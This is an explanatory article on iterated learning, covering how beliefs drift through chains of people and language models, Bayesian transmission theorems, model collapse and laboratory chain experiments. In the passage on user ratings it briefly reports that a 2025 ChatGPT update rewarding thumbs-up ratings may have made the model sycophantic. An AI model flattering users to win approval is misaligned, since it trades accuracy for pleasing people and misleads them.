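# Iterated learning between people and language models

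## How do people and language models come to learn from each other?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing, much of it by people. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a billion people now use such models, most often for help with writing. Users believe some of what they read in the models' output, and some of those beliefs turn up in their own writing. Developers then train later models on that writing. So people learn from models that learned from people, some of whom had already learned from earlier models.

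Researchers who study language and culture call this kind of process iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the output of an earlier learner who learned in the same way. They developed much of the theory before chatbots existed, to describe how people pass on stories and languages. Researchers began asking more recently what happens to shared beliefs when language models take part.

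### How a model takes up what people write

In pretraining, the model repeatedly guesses the next word of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the right word more likely. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that starts "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's guesses are close to random at first, but later favour plausible endings such as "right", "around" or "back". A pretrained model therefore produces statements roughly as often as people write them, including false ones.

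Preference training comes afterwards. People rate or compare the model's answers, and developers adjust the model toward answers that people rate highly. They often use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that brings a reward. The model learns what people approve of, which can differ from what they would write themselves.

### One claim around the loop

Suppose a small museum closes on Tuesdays, while most museums nearby close on Mondays. A model trained on little text about this museum gives a visitor Monday as the closing day. She has no reason to doubt the answer, goes on a Wednesday, and never learns that it was wrong. Her belief can reach a later model in three ways.

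If she publishes a travel post that mentions the Monday closing, it becomes public text, which developers gather in bulk. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with pages that the company's own crawler collected between about March 2013 and May 2026. That crawling began more than nine years before ChatGPT's release and continued for more than three years afterward. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives a crawling period of March 2024 to July 2026, entirely after ChatGPT's release, though a page crawled in 2024 may have been written much earlier.

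She may also rate an answer, for example by pressing the thumbs-down button when a model later tells her, correctly, that the museum closes on Tuesdays. Such ratings can affect training. An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI later judged that this change, together with others, may have helped make the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. Unlike a text, a rating cannot introduce the Monday claim to a model that never produces it, but it can make the claim more common in a model that sometimes does. Ratings also don't neutrally reflect what people think. Treiman, Ho and colleagues ran a bargaining game, described in *Role Reversals* in Communications of the ACM, and found that players who thought they were training an AI rejected unfair offers more often, even when they lost out by doing so.

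Or she may mention the closing day while asking a chatbot to plan her next trip. Stored conversations contain both her words and the model's replies. OpenAI reports training on interactions from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, unless users opt out. It reports no training on conversations with GPT-6 Astra itself, so the conversations used to train this model were with other models, mostly its predecessors. Anthropic may use chats when people send feedback or otherwise permit it, and may add data from its employees' use of internal versions. Neither company says in its summary how much of the training text came from each source.

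Text written by models can also become training data without first shaping a person's beliefs. Developers have models write training material, called synthetic data. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of such data for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic used some models that it never put on the market. Crawlers can also collect machine-written web pages directly. A person who wrongly believes that a museum is closed on Mondays may go there on a Monday and find it open, but a model that writes from what it has already learned has no such chance to discover the error. However, a developer knows which text its own models generated and can leave it out, while it has no record of where a person's beliefs came from.

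Some text falls between the two paths. Abdulhai and colleagues took essays that people had written in 2021, before language models were in wide use, and had models revise them based on expert feedback. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models changed the meaning significantly. An essay under a person's name can therefore contain a claim that the person never quite made, but which they come to believe if they read the revision and accept it.

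### Where the idea of iterated learning comes from

Experiments on the subject go back to the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett. His method of serial reproduction works like Chinese whispers. One person reads a story and later writes it down from memory, the next person reads that version and does the same, and so on. In *Remembering* (1932), Bartlett argued that a rumour, story or decorative design reaches its final form in a group through the successive reactions of many people, and he designed the experiments to study the combined effect of these reactions.

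Bartlett began his experiments before the book. Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, dates the earliest to 1913–1916 and notes that Bartlett first presented his memory studies as research on "conventionalization", the process by which foreign material changes toward familiar patterns when a new group takes it up. He therefore mostly chose material that was strange to his British subjects, such as Native American folk tales, in which changes toward the familiar were easy to see. His best-known examples, "canoes" becoming "boats" and "hunting seals" becoming "fishing", come from a related experiment in which the same person recalled one story several times. They show how one person's memory changes a story, while serial reproduction also shows what happens when the next person has only the altered version to go on.

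The linguist Simon Kirby gave iterated learning its modern form. *Spontaneous evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2001) describes a computer simulation in which artificial learners pass a language down the generations. The language has no structure at first. Each learner observes how others express certain meanings, then produces expressions that later learners learn from. The simulation includes no natural selection and no reward for communicating well, yet a language emerges in which the meaning of a whole expression follows from the meanings of its parts.

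Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, attributes the result to a bottleneck, in which each learner sees only a sample of the language and has to reconstruct the rest. A word that follows no rule survives only if every new learner happens to meet it, whereas learners can work out a regular expression they have never met, just as an English speaker understands "cyan pentagon" on first hearing it. Over many generations, the language comes to consist of what learners can rebuild from partial evidence. Similarly, anyone can guess a Monday closing for the museum from what museums usually do, but knowledge of a Tuesday closing survives only if somebody passes it on.

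*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) expresses Kirby's model mathematically. Each learner starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to the possible hypotheses before seeing any data. It then combines the prior with data to get the posterior, its updated probabilities.

Take Ben, who has never heard of the museum. Going by what museums usually do, he gives Monday a probability of 80 percent and Tuesday 20 percent. That is his prior. Then a friend tells him she thinks it closes on Tuesdays, and Ben considers such a remark three times as likely if Tuesday is right. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by how well the hypothesis predicts the remark:

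- Monday: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- Tuesday: 0.2 × 3 = 0.6

Rescaling these numbers to add up to one gives a posterior of 57 percent for Monday and 43 percent for Tuesday. Ben still leans toward Monday and tells Carla so. She has the same prior and puts the same trust in what she hears, so she weighs 0.8 × 3 against 0.2 × 1 and ends up 92 percent sure of Monday. Carla is far more confident than Ben, although he gave her no new evidence for Monday. His prior affected his own judgement and then counted again in hers, because she treated what he said as evidence.

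The friend, Ben and Carla form a transmission chain, a sequence in which each learner receives material only from the one before. Each step of learning and producing is a generation. For language models, a generation is one round of training, and the prior means the tendencies a model brings to new data. The chain is a simplification that makes the effects of learning easier to isolate. In reality, many people and several models learn at the same time, a web crawl mixes pages from many years, and people can observe the world for themselves.

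### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Ben and Carla illustrate drift toward a prior, in which people's reports move toward what they already expected. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, under certain conditions, a long chain ends up reflecting only the learners' prior. Drift is not always harmful. If the museum did close on Mondays and the friend had misremembered, Ben's prior would have corrected her mistake.

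Rare items can vanish even when learners have no expectations. If the museum opens its archive on one evening a year, and one in 200 posts about the museum mentions it, a learner who reads 100 of those posts at random has a 61 percent chance of seeing no mention of the evening. He has learned nothing false, but he cannot pass on what he never saw. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) raises this worry about language itself, warning that small changes can build up over training cycles until models lose quality and diversity, which is known as model collapse.

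Fixation occurs when a whole population settles on a false belief and keeps it. For example, if everybody thinks a museum closes on Mondays, nobody goes on a Monday, so nobody finds it open. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that the loop between people and language models will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs. The nearest counterpart in the mathematics of chains is what Griffiths and Kalish call a sink, a state that the chain can enter but never leave. A chain with several sinks gets stuck in one of them, and which one depends on where it started. The population may therefore settle on a belief that arose early by accident and that few people would have expected.

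The two problems have different remedies. Having each learner read more posts would help keep information about the archive evening in circulation, but it would do little to change the Monday belief if all the extra posts repeat it.

### Why clean training data do not settle the matter

An obvious response is to keep model output out of the training data, or at least to mix in enough human writing. There is good reason to think that this helps the models themselves. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) analyses repeated training on a mixture of real and synthetic text and concludes that a relatively small amount of real data stabilises the process, even when synthetic data are abundant. In that analysis the real data act as a stable signal, so the result doesn't show what happens if the people who supply the data are changing too.

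In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) describe model collapse as a loop in the data. They place their own concern "one step upstream, in people", because models may shape human behaviour before anyone records it as human data. They accept that developers can keep a training corpus clean by keeping text written before chatbots, filtering out machine-written text, or paying people to write something new. But they argue that none of these measures can restore the independence of the behaviour that produces the corpus.

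Detecting machine-written text and paying people to write can establish who wrote the words, but not where the writer's beliefs came from. The museum visitor wrote her travel post herself, so even a perfect detector would rightly let it through. If a developer paid her to write about the museum, she would sincerely write that it closes on Mondays.

Old text is less vulnerable to the objection than Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno allow. No chatbot influenced a guidebook from 1990, and no later event can change its text. But the guidebook won't include recent changes, such as a museum moving its closing day last spring. Models depend on recent writers for recent information, and the archive of text from before chatbots leaves out more as it ages.

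People have always copied from newspapers, teachers and one another, so their writing was never fully independent. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno compare the loop to the influence of the printing press, but say the new influence works faster, on a larger scale and mostly in private conversations. Scale seems to matter most, because it affects how errors combine. If a hundred visitors misremember the closing day independently, their mistakes scatter over the week and the right answer may still stand out. If all hundred asked the same model, their posts look like independent reports but provide only as much evidence as one.

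Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use "delegation" only for cases in which someone adopts an AI's recommendation in a consequential decision with little checking or thought. They say the evidence does not yet show how widespread this is. Most of the studies they cite measure willingness, adoption or self-reported use. They also grant that AI advice can improve poor decisions and show people options they would otherwise have missed, so people influenced by AI are not necessarily wrong. Their argument establishes that text written by a person can still depend on a model's output. To write independently, the person needs some other source, such as direct observation.

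## Why does a chain of learners drift toward its learners' expectations?

The expectation that Ben and Carla shared counted once for each of them, and in a longer chain it counts again with every learner. Griffiths and Kalish analyzed chains in which each learner picks a belief at random, in proportion to its posterior probability. They showed that after enough generations, the chance that a learner holds a given belief equals that belief's prior probability, whatever the first learner heard.

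### The chain, step by step

Each learner in the model forms a belief and then says something to the next. Write h for a hypothesis, such as "the museum closes on Mondays", and d for data, such as a remark that names a day. Two rules then describe the learner:

- The learning rule gives the probability that she adopts h after hearing d. For a Bayesian who samples, it is the posterior, P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d).
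- The production rule, P(d | h), gives the probability that someone who believes h says d.

Here P(h) is the prior, and P(d) is the overall probability of hearing d, averaged over the prior.

Ben was 57 percent sure of Monday and went with it, but a learner in his place who samples would adopt Tuesday 43 percent of the time. Griffiths and Kalish defend the assumption that learners sample by citing experiments in which people's choices match the probabilities in this way.

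Together the two rules give the probability of moving from one belief to another. The transition probability from Tuesday to Monday is the sum, over every remark a Tuesday believer might make, of the chance of that remark times the chance that the next learner adopts Monday on hearing it. The sequence of beliefs is therefore a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one.

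A stationary distribution is a set of probabilities that another generation leaves unchanged. If a chain can get from every belief to every other, and doesn't cycle through them with a fixed period, it has exactly one stationary distribution and approaches it from any starting point. So showing that the prior is stationary is enough to prove the theorem.

Suppose a learner holds each hypothesis with exactly its prior probability. Then she says d with probability P(d), because P(d) is the average over the prior. The next learner adopts h with probability

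Σ P(h | d) × P(d), summed over all possible remarks d.

By Bayes' rule, P(h | d) × P(d) equals P(d | h) × P(h), so the sum is P(h) times the total of P(d | h) over all remarks. That total is 1 because a person who believes h must make one of the remarks. The next learner therefore holds h with probability P(h), just as her teacher did.

Statisticians use the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw random samples from a joint distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. They redraw one variable at a time, given the current values of the others. If the two variables were a belief and a remark, they would draw a belief given the remark, then a remark given the belief, and so on. In the long run, each pair turns up in proportion to its probability under the joint distribution. A chain of learners does the same thing, with each person carrying out one round. Statisticians normally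 also hold some real observations fixed throughout, so the draws reflect them. The chain has no fixed observations. Ben's remark replaces the friend's, Carla's replaces Ben's, and only the prior stays the same in every round.

### An example with two closing days

Suppose everybody gives Monday a prior of 0.7 and Tuesday a prior of 0.3. Each person passes on one remark, and 90 percent of the time it names the day she believes in. A learner who hears "Monday" weighs 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 against 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so she gives Monday a probability of 95.5 percent. A learner who hears "Tuesday" weighs 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 against 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so she gives Monday a probability of 20.6 percent.

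The transition probabilities follow:

- Tuesday to Monday: 0.1 × 0.955 + 0.9 × 0.206 = 0.281
- Monday to Tuesday: 0.9 × 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.794 = 0.120

In the long run, moves in the two directions must balance. If m is the probability of Monday, then m × 0.120 = (1 − m) × 0.281, which gives m = 0.7, the same as the prior, as the theorem requires.

The speed of the drift depends on the second eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities. With two hypotheses, this is 1 minus the two probabilities of switching, here 1 − 0.281 − 0.120, or about 0.6. Each generation multiplies the remaining distance from the prior by this number. The number, written λ, also measures retention, since each learner's turn keeps 60 percent of the incoming distribution and replaces the other 40 percent with her prior. If the first person is certain of Tuesday, the chance that the next learner believes in Monday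 is 28 percent. It rises to 45, 55 and 61 percent over the next three generations, and by the tenth it is within half a percentage point of the prior's 70 percent.

Clearer communication slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends. If remarks name the believed day 99 percent of the time, retention rises to 0.95, and the influence of the starting point takes about 14 generations to halve. Three remarks from the same teacher, each 90 percent reliable, raise retention to 0.89. In both cases the chain still settles at 0.7. Griffiths and Kalish found the same in simulations with 260 possible languages, where giving each learner more data made languages last longer but didn't change their long-run frequencies.

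### What settles is a distribution

By the theorem, if a thousand such chains ran side by side, about 700 would hold Monday at any late generation and about 300 would hold Tuesday. Each chain would keep switching between the two days rather than settling on Monday. In the example, a spell of Monday lasts a little over eight generations on average, and a spell of Tuesday between three and four.

In *Model 16*, an online tutorial on simulating iterated learning, each learner hears ten utterances, each in one of two grammatical forms, and has no preference between the forms. In a single run of 20 learners, the number of utterances in the first form starts at five, rises to nine, falls to zero and climbs back to four. A stable pattern appears only when the tutorial averages over 10,000 runs. Griffiths and Kalish show that a very large population gives the same result if each person learns from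 one randomly chosen member of it. In such a population, 70 percent of people hold the Monday belief, while individual lines of teachers and pupils switch back and forth between beliefs.

A late learner's belief therefore carries almost no information about what the first person knew, so asking someone at the end of a long chain can be worse than asking no one. If 70 percent of museums really do close on Mondays, someone who always guesses Monday is right 70 percent of the time. Someone who asks the last member of a long chain about each museum is right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), because that member answers "Monday" for 70 percent of museums regardless of which ones actually close then.

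### Learners who pick the likeliest answer

Now suppose each learner maximizes, as Ben did, meaning she adopts whichever hypothesis has the higher posterior. At 90 percent reliability, a learner who hears "Tuesday" gives Tuesday a probability of 79 percent and adopts it, and one who hears "Monday" adopts Monday. Since every learner believes the day she hears, beliefs change only when a speaker names the wrong day, which happens 10 percent of the time in either direction. The chain therefore settles at a 0.5 probability of Monday. Any prior for Monday between 0.5 and 0.9 would give the same result.

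At 60 percent reliability, a learner who hears "Tuesday" gives Monday a weight of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and Tuesday a weight of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The remark is too weak to overcome the prior, so every learner picks Monday whatever she hears. At 70 percent reliability, a remark is exactly as strong as the prior, and above that, each learner picks the day she hears.

| Generations after a start at Tuesday | Samplers, 90% reliable | Maximizers, 90% reliable | Maximizers, 60% reliable |
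|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% believe Monday | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 45% | 18% | 100% |
| 5 | 65% | 34% | 100% |
| 10 | 70% | 45% | 100% |
| Long run | 70% | 50% | 100% |

So maximizing can erase the effect of a prior or turn a mild preference into unanimity. Ferdinand and Zuidema's *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule* (2009) simulated maximizers whose priors on three hypotheses were 70, 20 and 10 percent. The hypotheses ended up equally common when each learner received one piece of data, but their shares were 83, 15 and 3 percent when each received two.

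Uninformative remarks also strengthen the favourite. Suppose half the remarks in the museum example are unhelpful, such as "it was closed when we came by", and the other half are 90 percent reliable. A maximizer who hears an unhelpful remark always chooses Monday. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, the chain settles at 92 percent for Monday, even if the prior for Monday is only 51 percent.

Language models can fall on either side of this distinction. A model can spread its predictions over several hypotheses instead of committing to one. Griffiths and Kalish show that their result also covers such learners, as long as the learners produce data with the probabilities they have worked out. The remarks in the chain then settle at the frequencies the prior predicts, which in the museum example is 66 percent for "Monday" (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1).

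But users and developers often lower a setting called temperature, which makes a model favour its likelier answers. At a temperature of 1, the model samples words with the probabilities it has computed. At 0.5, it squares the probabilities and rescales them, which makes likely words likelier. If every learner in the museum chain did this and trusted the remarks as much as before, the share of "Monday" would rise from 66 to 83 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, each learner repeats the day she heard, so the chain keeps its first remark, right or wrong. If remarks are only 60 percent reliable, every learner at that temperature says "Monday" instead. Always giving the most likely answer can thus exaggerate a model's expectations or preserve a chance first remark, depending on how much weight the model gives to what it reads.

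It is unclear whether a language model counts as a sampler. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting the numbers inside a neural network, can amount to a search for the most probable hypothesis. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) apply the theorem to models trained on their own output, with temperatures of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. They describe the link as a structural correspondence and not a mathematical equivalence, which seems right. The theorem gives a reason to expect drift toward a model's tendencies, but it doesn't give the exact frequencies.

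### Do all learners share one prior?

In the proof, every learner has the same prior. Guo and colleagues arrange this by training a fresh copy of the same base model on the latest text in each generation, so that only the text passes down the chain. Commercial developers have no reason to do this, and people differ from models and from one another.

When Ferdinand and Zuidema gave samplers different priors, the outcome was the average of what each kind of learner would have produced alone. Maximizers followed no such simple rule. Even samplers may not produce a plain average, because a learner who retains less of what she hears shifts the chain more toward her own prior, which matters when people and models alternate.

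A harder problem is that the theorem treats priors as fixed, but they can change. Griffiths and Kalish stress that a prior need not be innate. It covers everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, including what the learner has picked up elsewhere. If people form their general idea of when museums close partly from chatbots, the chain changes the expectations toward which it drifts. The theorem therefore describes a single belief passing among people with settled views better than it describes a society revising all its views at once.

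### What if people learn from several teachers?

A person who reads ten travel posts, or a model trained on a web crawl, learns from many teachers. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, studied a large population of samplers in which each remark a learner hears may come from a different person. The learner still assumes that a single hypothesis produced all the remarks, and it picks one.

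In one example, learners give the favoured hypothesis a prior probability of 0.7, remarks are 95 percent reliable, and the population starts evenly split. If each learner hears two remarks, the share of the population holding that hypothesis rises to 92 percent. With three remarks it rises to 98.6 percent, but if all three came from a single teacher, it would reach only 70 percent.

This happens because learners overreact to a majority. If two remarks out of three favour Monday, one of them cancels the conflicting remark, and the remaining one is 19 times as likely if Monday is right (0.95 against 0.05). The learner therefore shifts toward Monday much more than a ratio of two to one would suggest. Common beliefs become more common, so the outcome again depends on the starting point. With a prior of 0.6 and three remarks per learner, the hypothesis favoured by the prior takes over if at least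 about 45 percent of the population hold it at the start. Below that, the other hypothesis takes over, even though every learner considers it less likely before hearing any remarks.

Ferdinand and Zuidema also found that samplers depart from the prior when they learn from a group. They explain that the proof no longer applies because remarks from people who disagree don't fit any single hypothesis the learner considers, so she calculates from a wrong assumption about where the data came from. Smith accepts that a more sophisticated learner, who knew that her informants might hold different beliefs, could restore the original result. How far the theorem holds for a model trained on a mixed web crawl therefore depends on how well the model distinguishes its sources.

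### What if learners can check for themselves?

In the basic theorem, learners get no evidence from outside the chain about which hypothesis is right. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, trace this to Griffiths and Kalish's assumption that the things people talk about carry no information about which language is correct. But a child who sees only very large and very small dogs has some reason to expect separate words for the two before she hears either word.

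Perfors and Navarro let such events count as evidence. If x stands for the events a learner sees and Q(x) for how often they occur, the chain settles close to Σ P(h | x) × Q(x), summed over all possible events. This is the belief that learners would reach on average from the events alone. The result is approximate and holds only if what each learner sees is fairly representative of the world.

Perfors and Navarro tested the idea with 36 squares that varied in size and in shade from black to white. In one condition the sizes fell into two groups with a gap between them, in another the shades did, and in a third both varied evenly. The first person in each chain learned random words for the squares, and each later person learned the words that the previous one had typed. After 20 people, the words in chains with a gap sorted the squares mainly by the dimension that had the gap. On a scale where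 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, the languages scored about 0.7 for that dimension and less than 0.1 for the other. With even variation, they matched neither. Perfors and Navarro call the results preliminary, and there were only two chains per condition, but all four chains with a gap showed the expected pattern.

Suppose the museum in the example really closes on Tuesdays, and each sampler hears one remark and also reads a sign, which she gets right 90 percent of the time. The long-run share of learners who believe it closes on Tuesdays rises from 30 to 68 percent, but a learner who read the sign and ignored everybody would be right 72 percent of the time, the figure Perfors and Navarro's formula gives. Listening to remarks makes learners slightly less accurate here because they treat a remark as 90 percent reliable, while remarks in this chain name the true closing day only 64 percent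 of the time. If only one learner in ten sees the sign, the share who believe the museum closes on Tuesdays reaches only 35 percent.

Hundreds of people can read the sign, one after another, without the chain ever becoming sure, because each learner passes on a single remark that doesn't show whether she was nearly certain or almost guessing. Beppu and Griffiths (2009), in *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, examined this with mathematical models and human participants. Knowledge built up over generations when learners could tell each other how plausible the various hypotheses were, but not when they could only watch what others did, even if they also observed the world for themselves. If each person in the museum chain passed on her exact probabilities, and the next person started from those instead of from the common prior, the odds in favor of Tuesday would be about 18 million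 to one after ten people, nine of whom had read the sign correctly.

### Chains that get stuck

If remarks are always accurate, a Tuesday believer always produces another Tuesday believer, and the same is true for the other day. The chain then never changes day, so retention is exactly 1 and the prior has no influence on the chain. The theorem excludes this case because it applies only to chains that can leave every state.

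Any small chance of error makes escape possible, and the theorem then holds, but only for a chain that runs long enough. At 99.9 percent reliability, the influence of the first belief in the museum example takes around 140 generations to halve. Language models have existed for far fewer generations than that, too few to distinguish a belief that a chain will eventually abandon from one that it will keep forever.

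### Learners who do not follow Bayes' rule

Researchers can predict where a chain will go without Bayes' rule if they can measure the transition probabilities directly. Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith (2017) did this with 512 people in *The cognitive roots of regularization in language*. Some saw an object named ten times with a mix of two made-up words, such as six of one and four of the other, and then named it ten times themselves. Others saw marbles of two colours drawn from a container and then predicted further draws. Some participants dealt with one object or container, and others with six at once. From the answers, Ferdinand and colleagues estimated how likely each mixture was to turn into every other and calculated the stationary distribution.

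Two of the conditions had almost the same variety after one generation but were predicted to differ in the long run. Variety is measured in bits, where 1 means an even mix of the two options and 0 means that only one option remains. After one generation, people who learned words for one object averaged 0.48 bits, and people who tracked six containers of marbles averaged 0.50. The predicted long-run figures were 0.16 and 0.43. Chains of word learners would use a single word about 80 percent of the time, while chains of marble watchers would use a single colour only about 40 percent of the time. The word chains would stay with one word for longer because people who had seen an object named with just one word rarely went back to using two.

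Ferdinand and colleagues calculated these long-run figures from single responses and did not run a chain. They also added a small probability to every transition, which guarantees that the calculated chain can leave every state. Guo and colleagues cite the work as evidence about learners trained by gradient descent, but the learners were people, so it can't show that language models behave in the same way. The method would also work for language models. To forecast a chain of models, one would have to measure how often a model switches away from each kind of answer once that answer dominates its training text, because two chains can have the same average change over one generation and still end up far apart.

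## Where do chains of people and chains of models end up?

Ferdinand and colleagues calculated where chains would end without running any. Other researchers have run whole chains, first with people and more recently with language models. Most of these chains moved toward something the learners already favoured. Whether that confirms the theorem depends on how well the experimenters knew the learners' expectations beforehand, and on what they asked each learner to do.

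### People who learn a rule from one another

A clean test needs a task in which people's expectations are already known, such as learning how one quantity depends on another. In earlier experiments, people found it easiest to learn that two quantities rise together in a straight line, and their first guesses tended to follow that rule.

In 2007, psychologists published a chain experiment on this task with 288 students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette. Each student saw a horizontal bar on a screen and set the height of a vertical bar, trying to follow a hidden rule that linked the two. During 50 training trials, the computer showed the correct height after every answer. During 50 test trials, it gave no feedback, and the student's answers became the "correct" heights in the next student's training. The students didn't know they were part of a chain.

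Each of the 32 chains had nine students. Eight chains began with a rising straight line, eight with a falling line, eight with a U-shaped curve and eight with random pairs of widths and heights. By the end, 28 chains had settled on the rising line, mostly within a few generations. These were the eight that had started with it and 20 of the other 24. Of the remaining four, three settled on the falling line, including two that had started with it, and one never settled.

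The exceptions are consistent with the theorem, which predicts a mixture of outcomes. A few chains should produce falling lines if students give that rule a small prior probability. But nine generations are too few to show whether those chains would eventually have switched, and nobody had measured the students' prior numerically. The experiment therefore supports the predicted direction of drift more firmly than the predicted frequencies.

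### Dots that drift to landmarks

In a much larger study, *Serial reproduction reveals the geometry of visuospatial representations*, Langlois, Jacoby and colleagues (2021) tested memory for positions in a picture through 85 online experiments with 9,202 people. A participant saw a dot on a picture, such as a triangle or a lighthouse, and later put it back from memory. The next participant saw the dot where the previous one had put it. For each picture, about 500 chains began with dots at random positions and ran for 20 steps.

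After one step, the dots still looked randomly scattered. They clustered measurably from the second step on, and by about the twentieth they had settled into a stable pattern around landmarks such as the corners and edges of simple shapes. One person's errors were too small to reveal the pattern, but errors in the same direction added up along the chain.

The dots may cluster because people expect them to be near landmarks and so misremember them as closer than they were. Or people may remember positions near landmarks more precisely, so a dot that drifts there tends to stay. To compare these explanations, Langlois and colleagues asked other participants whether a dot had moved between two showings of a picture. If memory were equally noisy everywhere and expectation alone caused the clustering, people should have been worse at this near landmarks. They were better, and the map of their accuracy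 closely matched the map of where the dots had collected, with an average correlation of 0.82 after correction for measurement noise.

Precision can't be the whole explanation either, because dots near each other tended to move in the same direction, which random error wouldn't produce. Langlois and colleagues therefore propose a model that combines the two. So the end of a chain can reflect both what learners copy accurately and what they expect, and the final pattern alone isn't enough to tell these apart.

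### Why languages don't shrink to a single word

A chain that drifts toward what is easy to learn can also lose most of what made the material useful. Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, taught people an invented language that had a different word for each of 27 moving pictures. The pictures combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. Each learner studied the words for about half of the pictures and then named all 27. The next learner studied a selection of those names. Four chains ran for ten generations.

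The first language was random, so learners had no way to work out the words they hadn't studied. By the tenth generation, the number of words had fallen from 27 to between two and five. In one chain, people called everything that moved sideways *tuge* and everything that spiralled *poi*, and they divided the bouncing objects by shape. Some late learners reproduced their predecessor's language perfectly, including words for pictures they had never studied, which was possible because the language no longer distinguished most of the pictures. The learners believed they were copying the language as well as they could, and none had set out to simplify it.

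In a second experiment, Kirby and colleagues discouraged ambiguity. When a word stood for several pictures, they kept only one of them, chosen at random, in the next learner's training set. This time between 12 and 23 words remained after ten generations, and the languages still became easier to learn. In one chain, nearly every word came to consist of one part for colour, one for shape and one for movement, so a learner who knew the parts could name a new picture without confusing it with the others.

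The filter was meant to imitate the need to be understood, but it was an imperfect substitute. Carr, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World*, replaced the grid of pictures with random triangles, which fall into no obvious categories. When participants only passed the language on, its 48 words fell to six or seven in most chains, and in one chain people ended up calling every triangle *mika*. Researchers call such a language degenerate. Adding a similar filter did not produce words with meaningful parts. Those appeared only when participants also had to use the language to communicate.

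*Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (2015) concludes from simulations and laboratory experiments that linguistic structure comes from a trade-off between learning, which favours simple languages, and communication, which favours languages that keep meanings apart.

Practical use could protect knowledge about museums in a similar way. Someone choosing a day to visit needs to know when each museum is closed, and has a reason to ask about exceptions.

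### Several teachers can preserve variation

In all these experiments, each learner had one teacher. Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017), in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, explain why several teachers might make a difference. They start from an earlier experiment with a made-up language whose two plural markers, *fip* and *tay*, varied unpredictably. Most participants reproduced the mixture fairly faithfully, but after five generations the choice had usually become predictable, with *fip* for some nouns and *tay* for others. The change began with accidents, as when one participant used *fip* slightly more often for giraffes and the next noticed the tendency and exaggerated it.

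When a learner hears several teachers, the chance imbalances in their speech partly cancel out. Suppose a speaker chooses between the two markers at random six times. The chance of a split of five to one or worse is 22 percent. If ten speakers do this and a learner hears all 60 choices, the chance of an equally lopsided split is less than one in a million. Smith and colleagues studied such groups with a mathematical model and a matching experiment, and they conclude that a population can keep its variation even when every member is biased against it.

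This seems to contradict Smith's 2009 model, in which learning from several people made the majority belief take over. But each learner in that model had to choose one hypothesis. Here, each learner estimates how often people use each marker, and so can conclude that some people say *fip* and some say *tay*. Variation in style or vocabulary is more like the second case, while a museum's closing day is more like the first because learners assume there is one right answer.

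### Using a chain to find out what a model expects

Researchers can run a chain on a language model without retraining it by putting each answer, or something derived from it, into the next prompt. Learning from material in the prompt is called in-context learning. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used such chains to estimate the priors of OpenAI's GPT-4.

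In one of their questions, the model predicts a man's lifespan from his current age. If it answers 80, a computer picks a random age between 1 and 80, say 34, and uses it as the man's age in a fresh prompt. The random age contains only a little information about the previous answer, so in every round the model has to rely on its own expectations for the rest. If the model samples its answers from its posterior, the theorem implies that late answers are samples from its prior.

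Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds with GPT-4 for each question, at a temperature of 1. They chose questions for which psychologists had already estimated human priors with the same method. On coin flips, both people and GPT-4 ended up with coins that nearly always land on the same side. On everyday quantities, such as the length of films and the baking time of cakes, the most common answers matched, but the full distributions sometimes differed. They differed most clearly for the reigns of pharaohs, which people overestimate because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt. GPT-4 gave more suitable answers.

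Zhu and Griffiths compared the models' results with people's by eye, since the human results were available only as published graphs. For questions about causes, they also ran a numerical test, asking GPT-4 to judge how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off and checking whether the prior from the chains helped to predict its judgements. For proteins that switch a gene on, predictions based on that prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's judgements, compared with 0.85 for predictions from a flat prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch a gene off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the flat prior gave a slightly smaller typical error. The chains may have found GPT-4's prior, but knowing it added little to the predictions in this test.

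### What if the model always gives its best guess?

Zhu and Griffiths say their method depends on the model sampling from its posterior. A temperature of 1 doesn't guarantee this, because a model that puts nearly all the probability on one answer will still give that answer almost every time.

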